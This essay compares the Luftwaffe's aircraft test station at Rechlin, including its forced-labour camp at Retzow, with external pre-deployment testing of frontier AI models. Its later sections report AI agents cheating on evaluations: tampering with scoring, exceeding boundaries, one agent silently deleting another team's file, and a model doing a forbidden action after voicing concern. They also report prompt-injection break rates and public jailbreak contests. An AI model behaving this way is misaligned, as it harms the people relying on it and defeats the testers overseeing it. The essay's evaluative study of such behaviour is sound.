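# Separating acceptance testing from development: the Luftwaffe's test centre at Rechlin and the independent evaluation of frontier AI

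## What Rechlin was, and who tests AI models today

When a product can do great harm, or a state means to rely on it in war, should the people who built it also decide whether it is fit for use? The German air ministry of the 1930s thought they should not, so it sent new military aircraft to its own test stations (Erprobungsstellen), where state engineers and pilots tested what private firms had built. The largest station was at Rechlin, on the Müritz lake in Mecklenburg, roughly 100 kilometres north of Berlin. The same question now applies to frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. The companies that train these models also run most of the tests and usually decide whether to release them, though a small number of outside bodies have begun testing them too.

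In developer testing, a maker tests its own product to improve it and to judge whether it is ready. In acceptance testing, the party that must accept, buy or permit the product tests it, or has it tested, to decide whether it may go forward. The methods can be identical. A company pilot and a state pilot may fly the same climb to the same height and record the same figures, but the company pilot is looking for faults to fix and the state pilot is looking for grounds to accept or reject the aircraft.

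Independence also comes in two forms. A tester is independent of the maker if the maker neither employs nor directs it, and independent of the customer if it does not answer to whoever ordered the product. The second form matters because a customer may dislike a bad test report as much as the maker does, for example when a ministry has promised its government a thousand bombers by a certain date. Rechlin's staff were independent of the aircraft firms but never of the air ministry, which ordered the aircraft and ran the station.

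### The station on the Müritz

Rechlin was older than the Luftwaffe. In 1916 the Prussian War Ministry began looking for a remote, thinly settled site within reach of Berlin where it could test new aircraft. The following year it claimed about 1,377 hectares of farmland, according to *Rüstung und Zwangsarbeit im nationalsozialistischen Mecklenburg und Vorpommern* (Albrecht, Ostrop and colleagues, 2007), a regional history of the arms industry and its forced workers. The Grand Duke of Mecklenburg-Schwerin opened the new flying test and training institute in August 1918, three months before the armistice. The Treaty of Versailles then barred Germany from developing or building military aircraft, and the installations were torn down in the early 1920s.

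Rebuilding began under cover in 1925. The Bundesarchiv's *Erprobungsstellen der Luftwaffe*, the German federal archive's guide to the stations' surviving files, describes the successive disguises. A flying club founded for the purpose bought the land on the state's behalf, and work started in the summer of 1926. From 1927/28 the aircraft maker Albatros leased the field, which passed as its test department. At the urging of the army's covert general staff, the association of the German aircraft industry took over at the end of 1929 and named the station after a different place, Staaken. For some seven years, then, the state's testers posed as employees of the industry whose aircraft they were testing, while actually reporting to the army's weapons office.

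The early station did little acceptance testing in the strict sense. Albatros, Heinkel, Arado and Dornier all sent aircraft to Rechlin, but the firms had developed them without any official specification, so the station had no stated requirement to test them against. Albrecht and colleagues describe its main task as getting through these types quickly and learning how far the industry had come. The station had fewer than 100 staff in 1931. Systematic trials had begun only in about 1928 and took place only in summer, and the army also tested aircraft at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, out of sight of the treaty powers.

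After 1933 the Nazi government turned the site into the largest test station in the country. The village of Rechlin was cleared, except for its church, and the state bought land around several neighbouring villages and moved about 1,300 people out in 1934 and 1935. The staff grew to 3,313 in 1938 and 4,078 at the end of 1943, more than half of them civilian employees. The Luftwaffe also used Rechlin as a showpiece after its existence became public in 1935. On 3 July 1939 the station put on a large demonstration for Hitler. Albrecht and colleagues judge that it seemed to confirm his belief that he could win a war with the aircraft already in service or about to enter it. Because the hosts choose what the visitor sees, such a demonstration is nearly the opposite of a test.

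Four groups of buildings lay around a roughly circular grass airfield. The Bundesarchiv lists their work as follows.

| Group | What it did |
|---|---|
| North | Management and technical administration; tests of airframes (from 1936), radio and navigation equipment, instruments and other equipment; aviation medicine; radio-frequency research |
| South | Tests of engines, materials, fuels and lubricants |
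| East | Tests of ammunition for aircraft guns, and of bombs |
| West | Military trials (1935 to 1938 only); inspection group and repair shop; recovery of wrecks; apprentice workshop |

A separate airfield at nearby Lärz had paved runways from 1939 for the heavier and faster types, and the first jets flew there from 1942. The engineer Christoph Regel, who had researched the station for almost 35 years, writes in *Die Geschichte der Flugerprobungstelle Rechlin* (2010) that Rechlin's engineers and pilots eventually tested nearly every German land aircraft of the period, as well as captured Allied aircraft. More than 300 members of the station died in accidents between 1927 and 1945.

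Seaplanes went to Travemünde on the Baltic instead of Rechlin. That station dated from 1928 and also tested sea mines, aerial torpedoes and carrier deck landings. Tarnewitz, open from 1937, tested guns, rockets and their installation in aircraft. Peenemünde-West followed in 1938 for rocket engines and guided weapons, Udetfeld in Silesia in 1940 for bombs and fuses, and Werneuchen near Berlin in 1942 for radar. Other stations were smaller or shorter-lived, including one at Foggia in Italy that later moved to Cazaux in France.

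Some of the test centres separated testing from development more sharply than others. Werneuchen was responsible for both developing and testing radar sets. Peenemünde went further in combining the two, as the Luftwaffe's station there stood beside the army's rocket establishment. The state brought soldiers, scientists and industry together at Peenemünde to work on a common set of weapons. Albrecht and colleagues regard places like Rechlin as the ordinary sort of establishment any army keeps to check what industry delivers, and Peenemünde as something new. Germany therefore kept testing separate from development for most aircraft while combining them for rockets.

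### Forced labour and the camp at Retzow

All of this work served the rearmament of the Nazi state and then its war of conquest. Tests at Munster-Nord, an army site that the Luftwaffe shared, included bombs and spray tanks for chemical weapons. Rechlin itself depended on forced labour from 1941. Short of workers, the authorities brought in growing numbers of prisoners of war and forced foreign workers, and later concentration camp prisoners.

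The camp stood at Retzow, 200 metres from the northern entrance to the Lärz airfield. Albrecht and colleagues report that from the spring of 1943 it held between 1,200 and 2,000 male prisoners, who worked ten to twelve hours a day under SS guard, extending the runways. In early July 1944 the SS replaced them with women from Ravensbrück, the main concentration camp for women. The new arrivals included many children. Between 1,300 and 3,000 prisoners, most of them Russian and French, did heavy earthwork, repaired bomb damage and dug trenches. They got one slice of bread a day, and watery soup at irregular intervals. Typhus broke out that autumn and a great many died. The SS regularly selected women it considered unfit to live, sent them back to Ravensbrück and killed them there.

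The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM), in *Ravensbrück*, lists Rechlin/Retzow among that camp's largest subcamps, which each held more than 1,000 prisoners. One of the women held there was Denise Rousseau-Villard, a member of the French Resistance. According to her family's account in the International Ravensbrück Committee's *Malchow*, prisoners camouflaged aircraft and dug out runways in frozen ground. They slept on cement without blankets and collected the dead in the mornings.

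The Germans deported Benedykt Bolinski from Poland in January 1941, when he was a boy. He worked first on building sites at Rechlin and then on a farm beside the railway station. In the memoir that Albrecht and colleagues print, he recalls guards making camp prisoners dig out unexploded bombs while covering them with submachine guns from a safe distance. He saw three prisoners shot on the road back to Retzow. When the Red Army arrived on 2 May 1945, it found 56 dead and 71 survivors in the camp. Most of the others had been driven west a day or two before. In 1950, exhumations at Retzow recovered 221 bodies. West German investigators in Ludwigsburg later looked into killings at the subcamp and on the evacuation marches. The Instytut Pileckiego catalogues their file as *Wyjaśnianie zabójstwa w podobozie Rechlin-Retzow*.

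This record is part of the history of the test programme itself, because the station flew its heaviest and fastest aircraft, including jets, from the runways that the prisoners extended. It also shows the limit of what good acceptance testing can achieve. Such testing establishes whether a product meets its customer's purpose, and competent work at Rechlin made the Luftwaffe more effective at what its leaders wanted from it.

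### From requirement to series order

In the normal course of things a new aircraft went through five steps.

1. The Technical Office (Technisches Amt), the air ministry department in charge of aircraft technology, set out a requirement: the role of the aircraft, its speed, range and armament, and often the engine.
2. The office gave one or more firms a development contract.
3. The firm built prototypes, which carried a V for *Versuch* (trial) and a number, so that the second Heinkel He 112 was the He 112 V-2. Company pilots flew them first. This was developer testing, and it could send an aircraft back to the workshop several times.
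4. The firm handed a prototype over to a test station. State pilots and engineers flew it, measured it and reported to the ministry.
5. The ministry decided whether to place a series order. Production normally began with a small pre-production batch, the zero series, which gave the stations and the first service crews something close to the final aircraft to work with.

In the fourth step, Rechlin checked speed, rate of climb, range and ceiling against the required figures, along with strength, stability and control. Its engineers also assessed the cockpit layout and how easily mechanics could maintain and repair the aircraft. Rechlin evaluated the aircraft type, while ministry inspectors at the factories checked each finished machine as it left.

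From 1941 the Luftwaffe added a further stage of testing for many aircraft and weapons. Special trial units, some formed for a single type and dissolved soon afterwards, tried new equipment under service conditions. It takes ordinary crews and mechanics to find out whether a unit can keep a bomber flying, which a test station can't learn by measuring the aircraft's speed. According to the Bundesarchiv, a trial squadron for the Heinkel He 177 bomber formed at Lärz in February 1942 and lasted until September 1943, when its men went to a bomber wing.

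The ministry separated these functions on paper when it created the Technical Office in October 1933, giving research, testing and procurement a division each. All three divisions had the same chief, however. The ministry reorganised the test command repeatedly, but for most of the period the stations answered to the office that had written the requirement and would place the order. The manufacturer controlled only the third step, while the customer controlled the other four and in practice could run them together when it was in a hurry.

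### Testing AI models before release

The nearest equivalent to the fourth step is pre-deployment testing, in which an AI model is tested before its developer releases it to the public. This testing is made up of model evaluations, each consisting of a set of tasks, fixed conditions under which the model attempts them, and a rule for scoring the result. To test hacking ability, for example, an evaluator may give a model a command line on a closed network of deliberately vulnerable computers and count how many it breaks into without help. The evaluator then compares the score with an earlier model's score, human experts' performance, or a threshold the developer set in advance.

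Some evaluations measure what a model can do. Others test its safeguards by trying to get past the training and filters that should stop it from helping with, say, a biological weapon. A third group examines how the model behaves when it can choose what to do, such as whether it deceives its users or exceeds its instructions. The result of a capability test depends heavily on elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and further training to bring out a model's full ability. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or only that the tester failed to elicit it, just as a cautious pilot may never reach an aircraft's top speed.

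The AI developer's position in the five steps is unusual because it writes its own requirement, pays for the development, builds the model, tests it and in most cases decides on release. Millions of people and firms will buy access afterwards, but none of them ordered the model and very few could test it for dangerous abilities, so no single customer has the role the air ministry had. Developers also commonly use a model among their own staff and systems before release, a practice known as internal deployment. An external evaluator, meaning any government body, non-profit or company outside the developer that tests its models, generally reports its findings and leaves the decision to the developer, though legal powers over release differ between jurisdictions. Such testing is independent of the developer to some degree, but it counts as acceptance testing only if somebody can act on the result.

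In late 2026, AI developers still do most of the testing of their own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind evaluate their models during training and again before release, under safety frameworks they wrote themselves. They publish much of what they find in documents called system cards or model cards. A developer may also present its conclusion as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

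The British government was the first to build a large body for testing AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading developers' models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and for the ability to act autonomously, and it tries to break the models' safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The center focuses on national security risks and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It has also evaluated Chinese models such as DeepSeek's.

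The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator, unlike the British and American bodies, which test models but have no power to permit or forbid them. It supervises the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Those rules require developers of the most capable models to carry out their own evaluations, and allow the office to evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

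Several non-profits work alongside the governments. METR, in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. SecureBio tests what models know about biology that could help someone cause a pandemic. Commercial testers include Irregular, which specialises in cyber evaluations, and Gray Swan, which organises attempts to make models break their rules. Developers hire firms like these directly, so a tester's client is often the company whose model it is testing.

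## Testing competing products side by side

The air ministry gave several firms the same requirement for each of its most important aircraft and compared what they built. The Messerschmitt Bf 109 won the best-known of these contests, became the Luftwaffe's standard fighter, and stayed in production until the end of the war. AI testers now run similar contests, giving several companies' models the same tasks and publishing the scores together.

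### The fighter competition of 1934 to 1937

*Jagdflugzeug Heinkel He 112* (Koos, 2016) describes the contest from the losing side, using the ministry's development programme of 1 November 1935 and Heinkel's own papers. In December 1933 the ministry told its development group to find a single-seat pursuit fighter, and in February 1934 it passed the task to industry. Three firms received contracts: Arado for the Ar 80, the Bayerische Flugzeugwerke (Messerschmitt's firm) for the Bf 109, and Heinkel for the He 112. Focke-Wulf was invited only in September 1934 and entered the Fw 159.

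The firms started at different times. Heinkel's designers began work on a fighter in the autumn of 1933 and showed the project to Erhard Milch, the ministry's state secretary, that December. They had a mock-up by May 1934, four months before Focke-Wulf joined the competition. Koos thinks the ministry may have brought in the other firms only after Heinkel had begun, though he has found no direct proof.

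Heinkel's chief pilot, Gerhard Nitschke, first flew the He 112 V-1 on 1 September 1935. No German engine that was powerful enough was ready, so the aircraft had a British Rolls-Royce Kestrel. Nitschke reported no serious irregularities but found too much friction in the ailerons, heavy elevator forces and poor directional stability. Heinkel could fix all of these fairly cheaply.

State pilots first flew the He 112 shortly before mid-November 1935, when staff from the Travemünde test station came to Heinkel's works at Marienehe, near Rostock, and flew the V-1. In December the station began its own tests of the aircraft at Travemünde. The ministry also raised its order for pre-production He 112s from seven to twelve.

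Meanwhile, Heinkel kept changing the design. In January 1936 its engineers began work on a fuselage for a larger engine and on a thinner wing, 1.10 metres shorter than the first. The new wing was expected to make the aircraft faster, but it would probably also widen its turns in combat. The prototypes at Travemünde were therefore already an older design than the fighter Heinkel meant to sell.

The He 112 and the Bf 109 flew comparison trials at Travemünde in mid-April 1936, and Koos calls the result a disaster for Heinkel. On 15 April the He 112 V-2 went into a flat spin, in which an aircraft rotates with its nose near the horizon and its controls lose most of their effect. The pilot, Nitschke, could not recover and escaped by parachute. He worked for Heinkel, so company pilots flew in the state's trial as well as in their companies' own tests.

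According to Koos, the Bf 109 was already ahead of the He 112 before that day, for two reasons. It was somewhat faster, which the testers could measure in flight, and it was easier to manufacture. Messerschmitt had used a light shell construction without conventional frames, whereas the He 112 had a more traditional structure and an elaborate bent wing that took a lot of work to build. Test flights could not reveal this second advantage, so the ministry had to judge it from drawings, factories and estimates of labour. The ministry had good reason to give ease of manufacture weight, because Germany was rearming quickly.

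The ministry made its final decision for the Bf 109 early in 1937. It also dropped the idea of using the He 112 on an aircraft carrier and allowed Heinkel to seek buyers abroad. The firm exported 82 He 112s to Japan, Spain, Romania and Hungary.

The competition flights that Koos describes took place at Marienehe and Travemünde, although popular accounts often place the contest at Rechlin, the most famous of the stations. Rechlin comes into his account only in 1937, when it lent a pilot, Erich Warsitz, for trials of a rocket engine in a converted He 112. Koos also writes that the He 112 B-1 and B-2 production versions that appear in the literature never existed, and that the supposed rule for telling an A from a B by its cockpit is a later guess. He gives no figure for the Bf 109's lead in speed, so his account is better evidence that it was faster than of how much faster it was.

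### What the comparison adds to the maker's figures

Heinkel's data sheet of May 1939 for the export He 112 lists a top speed of 485 km/h at 4,000 metres and a climb to that height in six minutes. Such figures depend on the aircraft's weight, the engine's condition, the air temperature and the accuracy of the instruments, so a buyer may be unable to compare the speeds two firms publish, even if both firms are honest.

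A side-by-side trial removes many of the errors that make separate tests hard to compare. If the station's timing equipment adds 10 km/h to every speed, the difference between the two aircraft stays the same. The same goes for a warm day or a generous altitude correction. The tester also chooses the manoeuvres, and can include some that a maker would prefer not to publicise.

Testing two products side by side cancels out only the errors that affect both equally. The He 112 V-1 had the Kestrel engine, while the V-2 had the German Jumo 210, so flying the V-1 against a rival with a Jumo would partly have compared engines. The choice of pilot creates a similar problem. Nitschke knew the He 112 better than any state pilot and could probably get more out of it, but he worked for the firm that hoped to win. Having one state pilot fly every entrant makes the comparison between firms fairer, though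 he may not get the best performance from each aircraft.

Winning the comparison also does not make an aircraft fit for service. If all four fighters had been prone to unrecoverable spins, one of them would still have come first. A losing aircraft can still be useful, and foreign customers evidently thought the He 112 was.

### What AI testers have to hold equal

An AI model's score depends on the tools and software the tester connects to it and on how long the tester lets it run, just as an aircraft's performance depends on its engine.

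| Condition | What goes wrong if it differs between models |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Two versions of a benchmark can share a name and differ in difficulty; a model may also have seen some of the answers in training |
| Tools | A model with a debugger or web access can solve problems that defeat the same model without them |
| Elicitation | Prompts and agent software written around one model may suit another badly |
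| Computing budget | More time, more text to reason in or more attempts usually means more solved tasks |
| Number of runs | The best of ten attempts is not comparable with the average of ten, and a handful of runs leaves a lot to chance |

Elicitation is the hardest of these to equalise, for the same reason that the choice of pilot was hard to equalise. A tester can give every model the same prompts and software, or spend equal effort getting the best out of each. The first method suits a buyer who wants to put a model into an existing system. The second is better for judging how dangerous a model is, since an attacker will adapt the software to the model.

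A well-known disagreement over OpenAI's o3 model involved nearly every row of the table. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that built the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used stronger supporting software or more computing power. It also noted that the two tests may have used different sets of problems, 180 in an earlier version of the benchmark and 290 in a later one. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI's original chart had included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for a more modest setting. Both figures could be correct, but only the lower one was much use to a customer judging the product on sale.

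The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided most of these problems in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its report on three OpenAI models. It tested all three on the same cyber range, a closed network that imitates a company's systems. Security reviewers had checked the range's design, and its builders had not planted a way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model included as a control, failed every time.

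GPT-6 Astra's result should count as 11 out of 11, because the fault was in the equipment. Both newer models therefore have the top score, so the range cannot rank them, but it does separate them from the older model beyond reasonable doubt. The control's failures also make it unlikely that the range was simply easy, a check that a maker's figures seldom provide.

### Comparisons by the American government

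The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publishes comparisons of AI models from different countries. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and found it about eight months behind the frontier. The tests covered five areas and nine benchmarks, Digital Today reported, and the model performed roughly as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

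CAISI combines results from many benchmarks by placing models on a single scale. NIST (2026), the center's parent institute, explains in its summary of a later comparison that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are one to one. A model 400 points higher would have odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 200 points above Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model. That lead multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, about 3.2, and would raise a 50% chance to about 76%.

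In July 2026 CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. CAISI judged that the model probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from that February, but well below the strongest closed American models. The report lists the developer's own results beside CAISI's, but Z.ai had reported none for cyber capabilities, so CAISI's figure was the only one in that comparison.

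The reliability of these rankings depends on how much testing was done. For a preliminary comparison that included Kimi K3, CAISI estimated the model's cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all about developing exploits. The other models had attempted more tasks across more kinds of cyber work, so CAISI gave Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval. If a model solves half of 41 independent tasks, the standard error of its score is about 8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for 400 tasks. The wider interval allows for chance, but it cannot fully account for the narrow range of tasks, because a model could be unusually good at developing exploits and ordinary at other cyber work.

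Identical tasks can also be an unequal test if one model finds a way round them. In a review of old test records, NIST describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task using information that the test designers never meant it to have, raising its score without any improvement in its ability. NIST's reviewers confirmed each reported case by hand but warned that their search may have missed others. They also cautioned against reading the counts as absolute claims about any model, because they had collected the data for other purposes and the models and numbers of attempts differed between benchmarks.

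### Gray Swan's test of cheating

Gray Swan compared models on cheating. On 1 December 2026 the company launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. The company's researchers write the benchmarks, run new releases on them and keep the test items private so they stay out of training data.

The benchmark for reward hacking tests whether agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software components. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished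 without reporting this.

Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated and averages it over the 25 scenarios. It has results for 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
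| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The order changes on the tracker's benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, puts two Gemini 4 models first, with break rates of 2.3% and 2.5%. At the other end, attackers had a 94.3% chance of breaking Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 different attacks. A ranking therefore holds for the property tested, and a buyer who wants an agent to read strangers' emails should look at a different benchmark from a buyer worried about shortcuts.

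Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break the models without knowing which one they face. The test pilots at Travemünde could not have worked blind. In the contest of 16 to 27 November, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for the same Nemotron model. Attackers invent their methods as they go, so the models do not all face the same questions, but anonymity at least keeps a company's reputation from influencing the attacks.

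Cheating rates from different testers should not be compared directly. When AISI studied cheating in its own cyber evaluations in July 2026, it counted any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. It used an AI monitor to search the records and treated the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor could miss cases. The Decoder reported that every frontier model in the study had tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a forbidden action and then carried it out. A higher rate in AISI's study than in Gray Swan's might reflect a model more prone to cheating, a stricter rule or a cyber exercise with a stronger incentive to cheat.

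### When a difference is larger than chance

GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% are both low, and whether the gap between them means anything depends on how many runs produced it. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ from *n*₁ and *n*₂ independent runs, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

The standard error is the typical amount by which the measured difference would change by chance if somebody repeated the whole test. Researchers usually take a difference seriously only if it is at least two standard errors, because chance produces one that large only about 5% of the time when the true rates are equal.

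If each model had 500 independent runs, the two terms under the root are 0.008 × 0.992/500 and 0.041 × 0.959/500, which gives a standard error of 0.97 percentage points. The gap of 3.3 points is 3.4 times as large, so chance is a poor explanation. If each model had only 100 runs, the standard error rises to 2.2 points and the same gap is only 1.5 standard errors.

With 100 runs per model, the smaller test gives only weak evidence of a difference, since the rates correspond to about one cheating run for one model and four for the other. If both models cheated equally often, each of those five runs would be equally likely to come from either model, like a coin toss, and five tosses split four to one or more unevenly 37.5% of the time. The formula is also only approximate for such small counts.

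Both run counts are assumptions. The design cannot be exactly five runs in each of 25 scenarios, or 125 in total, because every score would then be a multiple of 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%. Some scenarios probably have several variants. Faisal's interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If it is a 95% interval, its width suggests roughly 140 independent runs. If both models had 140 runs, the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is about 1.8 standard errors. This is fair evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Claude Fable 5.2 in these scenarios, but it falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

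Repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent, because whether the scenario offers a given model a loophole it will exploit stays much the same from run to run. The raw number of runs therefore overstates how much the tester has learned. A model that deletes the other team's file on the first run will probably delete it on later runs too, and one that misses the file will probably keep missing it. Statisticians express this similarity as a correlation, ρ, between runs of the same scenario. With *m* runs per scenario, the effective number of runs is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

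If 500 runs consist of 20 attempts at each of 25 scenarios and ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 4.8. The runs are then worth about 104 independent ones, which brings the gap back to about 1.5 standard errors. If every model always behaved the same way in a given scenario, ρ would be 1 and the 500 runs would carry no more information than 25. Adding new scenarios then helps far more than repeating old ones.

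Because all the models face the same scenarios, a tester can subtract one model's cheating rate from another's within each scenario and calculate the standard error from the 25 differences. This usually gives a more precise comparison than the formula for two separate groups. If a scenario raises every model's cheating rate, its effect largely cancels out in the subtraction, much as a warm day at Travemünde slowed both fighters. However, 25 scenarios are still a small sample of the work that companies give to agents.

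These problems don't undermine the difference between the extremes of Gray Swan's table. Even if each model's result counted as only 25 independent observations, the 62-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash would exceed six standard errors. The order of models ranked close together is less certain. The 20 models form 190 pairs, and if all the models cheated equally often, about nine or ten pairs would still differ by at least two standard errors by chance.

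### First place and a fixed threshold

A buyer can use a ranking to choose among models, but deciding whether a model is safe enough to release requires a fixed threshold, set without regard to how its competitors performed. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with a cheating rate of 0.8%, but at that rate an organisation running 10,000 agent tasks a day would have about 80 cases of cheating. Everyday work may offer fewer loopholes than Gray Swan's scenarios, so the real number could be much lower. Whether 80 cases a day is tolerable depends on what the agents are able to damage.

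Checking a model against a threshold for rare failures also takes more testing than ranking it against other models. If a model gets through *n* independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 125 clean runs, the rate could still be 2.4%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 clean runs, and more if the runs resemble one another. By contrast, the loss of the He 112 V-2 in one unrecoverable spin was enough to prove that the danger existed, though it could not establish how often such spins would occur.

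Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, uses both comparisons and fixed thresholds. Anthropic ranks the pair as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. For chemical and biological weapons, it instead applies two fixed levels, which don't depend on how rival models perform. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

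## Testers who know enough to judge

Testing a new aircraft or AI model takes people who can tell a serious fault from a trivial one and recognise a poor explanation from the maker. Few people outside the aircraft industry knew enough to do this in the 1930s, and few outside the AI companies know enough about frontier models now. Rechlin relied on engineers and pilots who also went to work for the aircraft firms, sometimes while still on the station's staff. AI evaluators hire many of their experts from the companies whose models they test.

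### Engineers who flew

Rechlin's first engineers largely found their own work. Norbert Biege, in a local history collection from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, quotes an engineer who joined Rechlin in 1926 in a very small group, where each man worked wherever he was most needed. As the staff grew into the thousands, the station divided the work among specialist groups. It also trained more than 100 apprentices.

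Travemünde had a similar division of labour by 1933, according to the Bundesarchiv. One group kept the pilots ready to fly, while another prepared the trials, evaluated the measurements and wrote the reports. Engineers could therefore check a pilot's opinion of an aircraft against the recorded figures before anything went to the ministry.

The most useful pilots understood both flying and engineering. Lutz Warsitz told Hawkes in an interview for the website Airforce Technology that his father, Erich, flew almost every kind of propeller aircraft that Rechlin tested between 1934 and 1936. Erich was also studying automotive and aircraft engineering, which helped him report technical faults to the engineers.

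Germany also had a formal route for such people. A graduate engineer could train as a *Flugbaumeister* at the aeronautical research institute in Berlin-Adlershof, learning to fly and test aircraft before taking a state examination. Melitta von Stauffenberg, one of the best-known engineer-pilots at Rechlin, had worked at the same institute and then for the instrument maker Askania. At Rechlin she flew test dives in bombers and evaluated the measurements herself.

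People with these skills were also valuable to the aircraft firms. According to The First Jet Pilot, a website about Warsitz, the ministry seconded him to Heinkel late in 1936 for the rocket trials in the He 112. The ministry chose him for his test experience and technical knowledge, and because he was unmarried. Hans-Joachim Pancherz worked as a test pilot at Rechlin in 1934 and joined Junkers in 1940, where he flew its largest aircraft.

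Even the transport links were good. From early 1937 Lufthansa flew a special route from Berlin to Rechlin and Travemünde at the ministry's request.

### Carl Francke and the He 177

Carl Francke headed Rechlin's department E 2 when he made the first flight of the He 177 bomber for its manufacturer, Heinkel. *Der Weg zur Heinkel He 177* (Koos, 2004) describes how the station had already influenced the aircraft's design.

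The He 177 began as a fast long-range bomber. At a meeting in Rechlin in November 1937, representatives of Heinkel and its competitor Junkers learned that the aircraft would also have to make steep gliding attacks and pull out fairly sharply. Its structure had to carry four times the normal load at speeds up to 700 km/h, so Heinkel needed to redesign it and abandon its schedule.

The cockpit also went through several versions. Early in 1938 the Technical Office asked for nose guns that could fire up to 90 degrees to the side, and Heinkel discarded its first design. It then planned a modified underside for the fourth to eighth prototypes. In March 1939 the Rechlin station demanded a completely new cockpit for the production aircraft. No He 177 had flown yet, so the station's engineers must have relied on drawings, mock-ups and their experience of other aircraft.

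Ernst Heinkel engaged Francke to make the first flight on 20 November 1939. Francke ended the flight after 20 minutes because the engines' oil had reached 120°C, but he reported that it had been "good in every respect". The ministry did not issue its formal order for this prototype until 27 February 1940. Francke was therefore flying during developer testing, in an aircraft that his station was due to receive for its trials.

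Francke was valuable to Heinkel because he was an experienced engineer and pilot who knew what Rechlin would look for. Rechlin also benefited, since one of its department heads now had first-hand knowledge of the aircraft. But if Rechlin later found serious faults in the aircraft's handling, it would have to qualify the favourable report Francke had written for Heinkel.

Further flights soon showed that the tail surfaces had to be about 40% larger. Nobody can explore an aircraft's handling in 20 minutes, so this does not prove that Francke had been lenient. But his report does show how generous the standard for a successful first flight was. An acceptance report would have needed to give the overheating more weight.

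Rechlin's cockpit demand was also only one of many changes. By January 1939, two months before that demand, the bomber's planned weight had risen from 25 tonnes to 28 or 29, and its cruising speed at a range of 6,700 kilometres had fallen from 495 to 460 km/h. Koos blames the delays mainly on the ministry's excessive and contradictory requirements and on technical difficulties. He also mentions intrigues in the industry and Heinkel's dismissal of his technical director.

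### Approving the remedy

Francke appears again in the history of the Messerschmitt Me 210, a twin-engined fighter-bomber that went into production with dangerous faults. *Messerschmitt Me 210* (falkeeins, 2023), a post on an aviation history blog, includes an extract from a letter that Messerschmitt sent Francke on 25 March 1942. More than 300 of the aircraft existed by then, and many were swinging out of control on the ground when the undercarriage failed.

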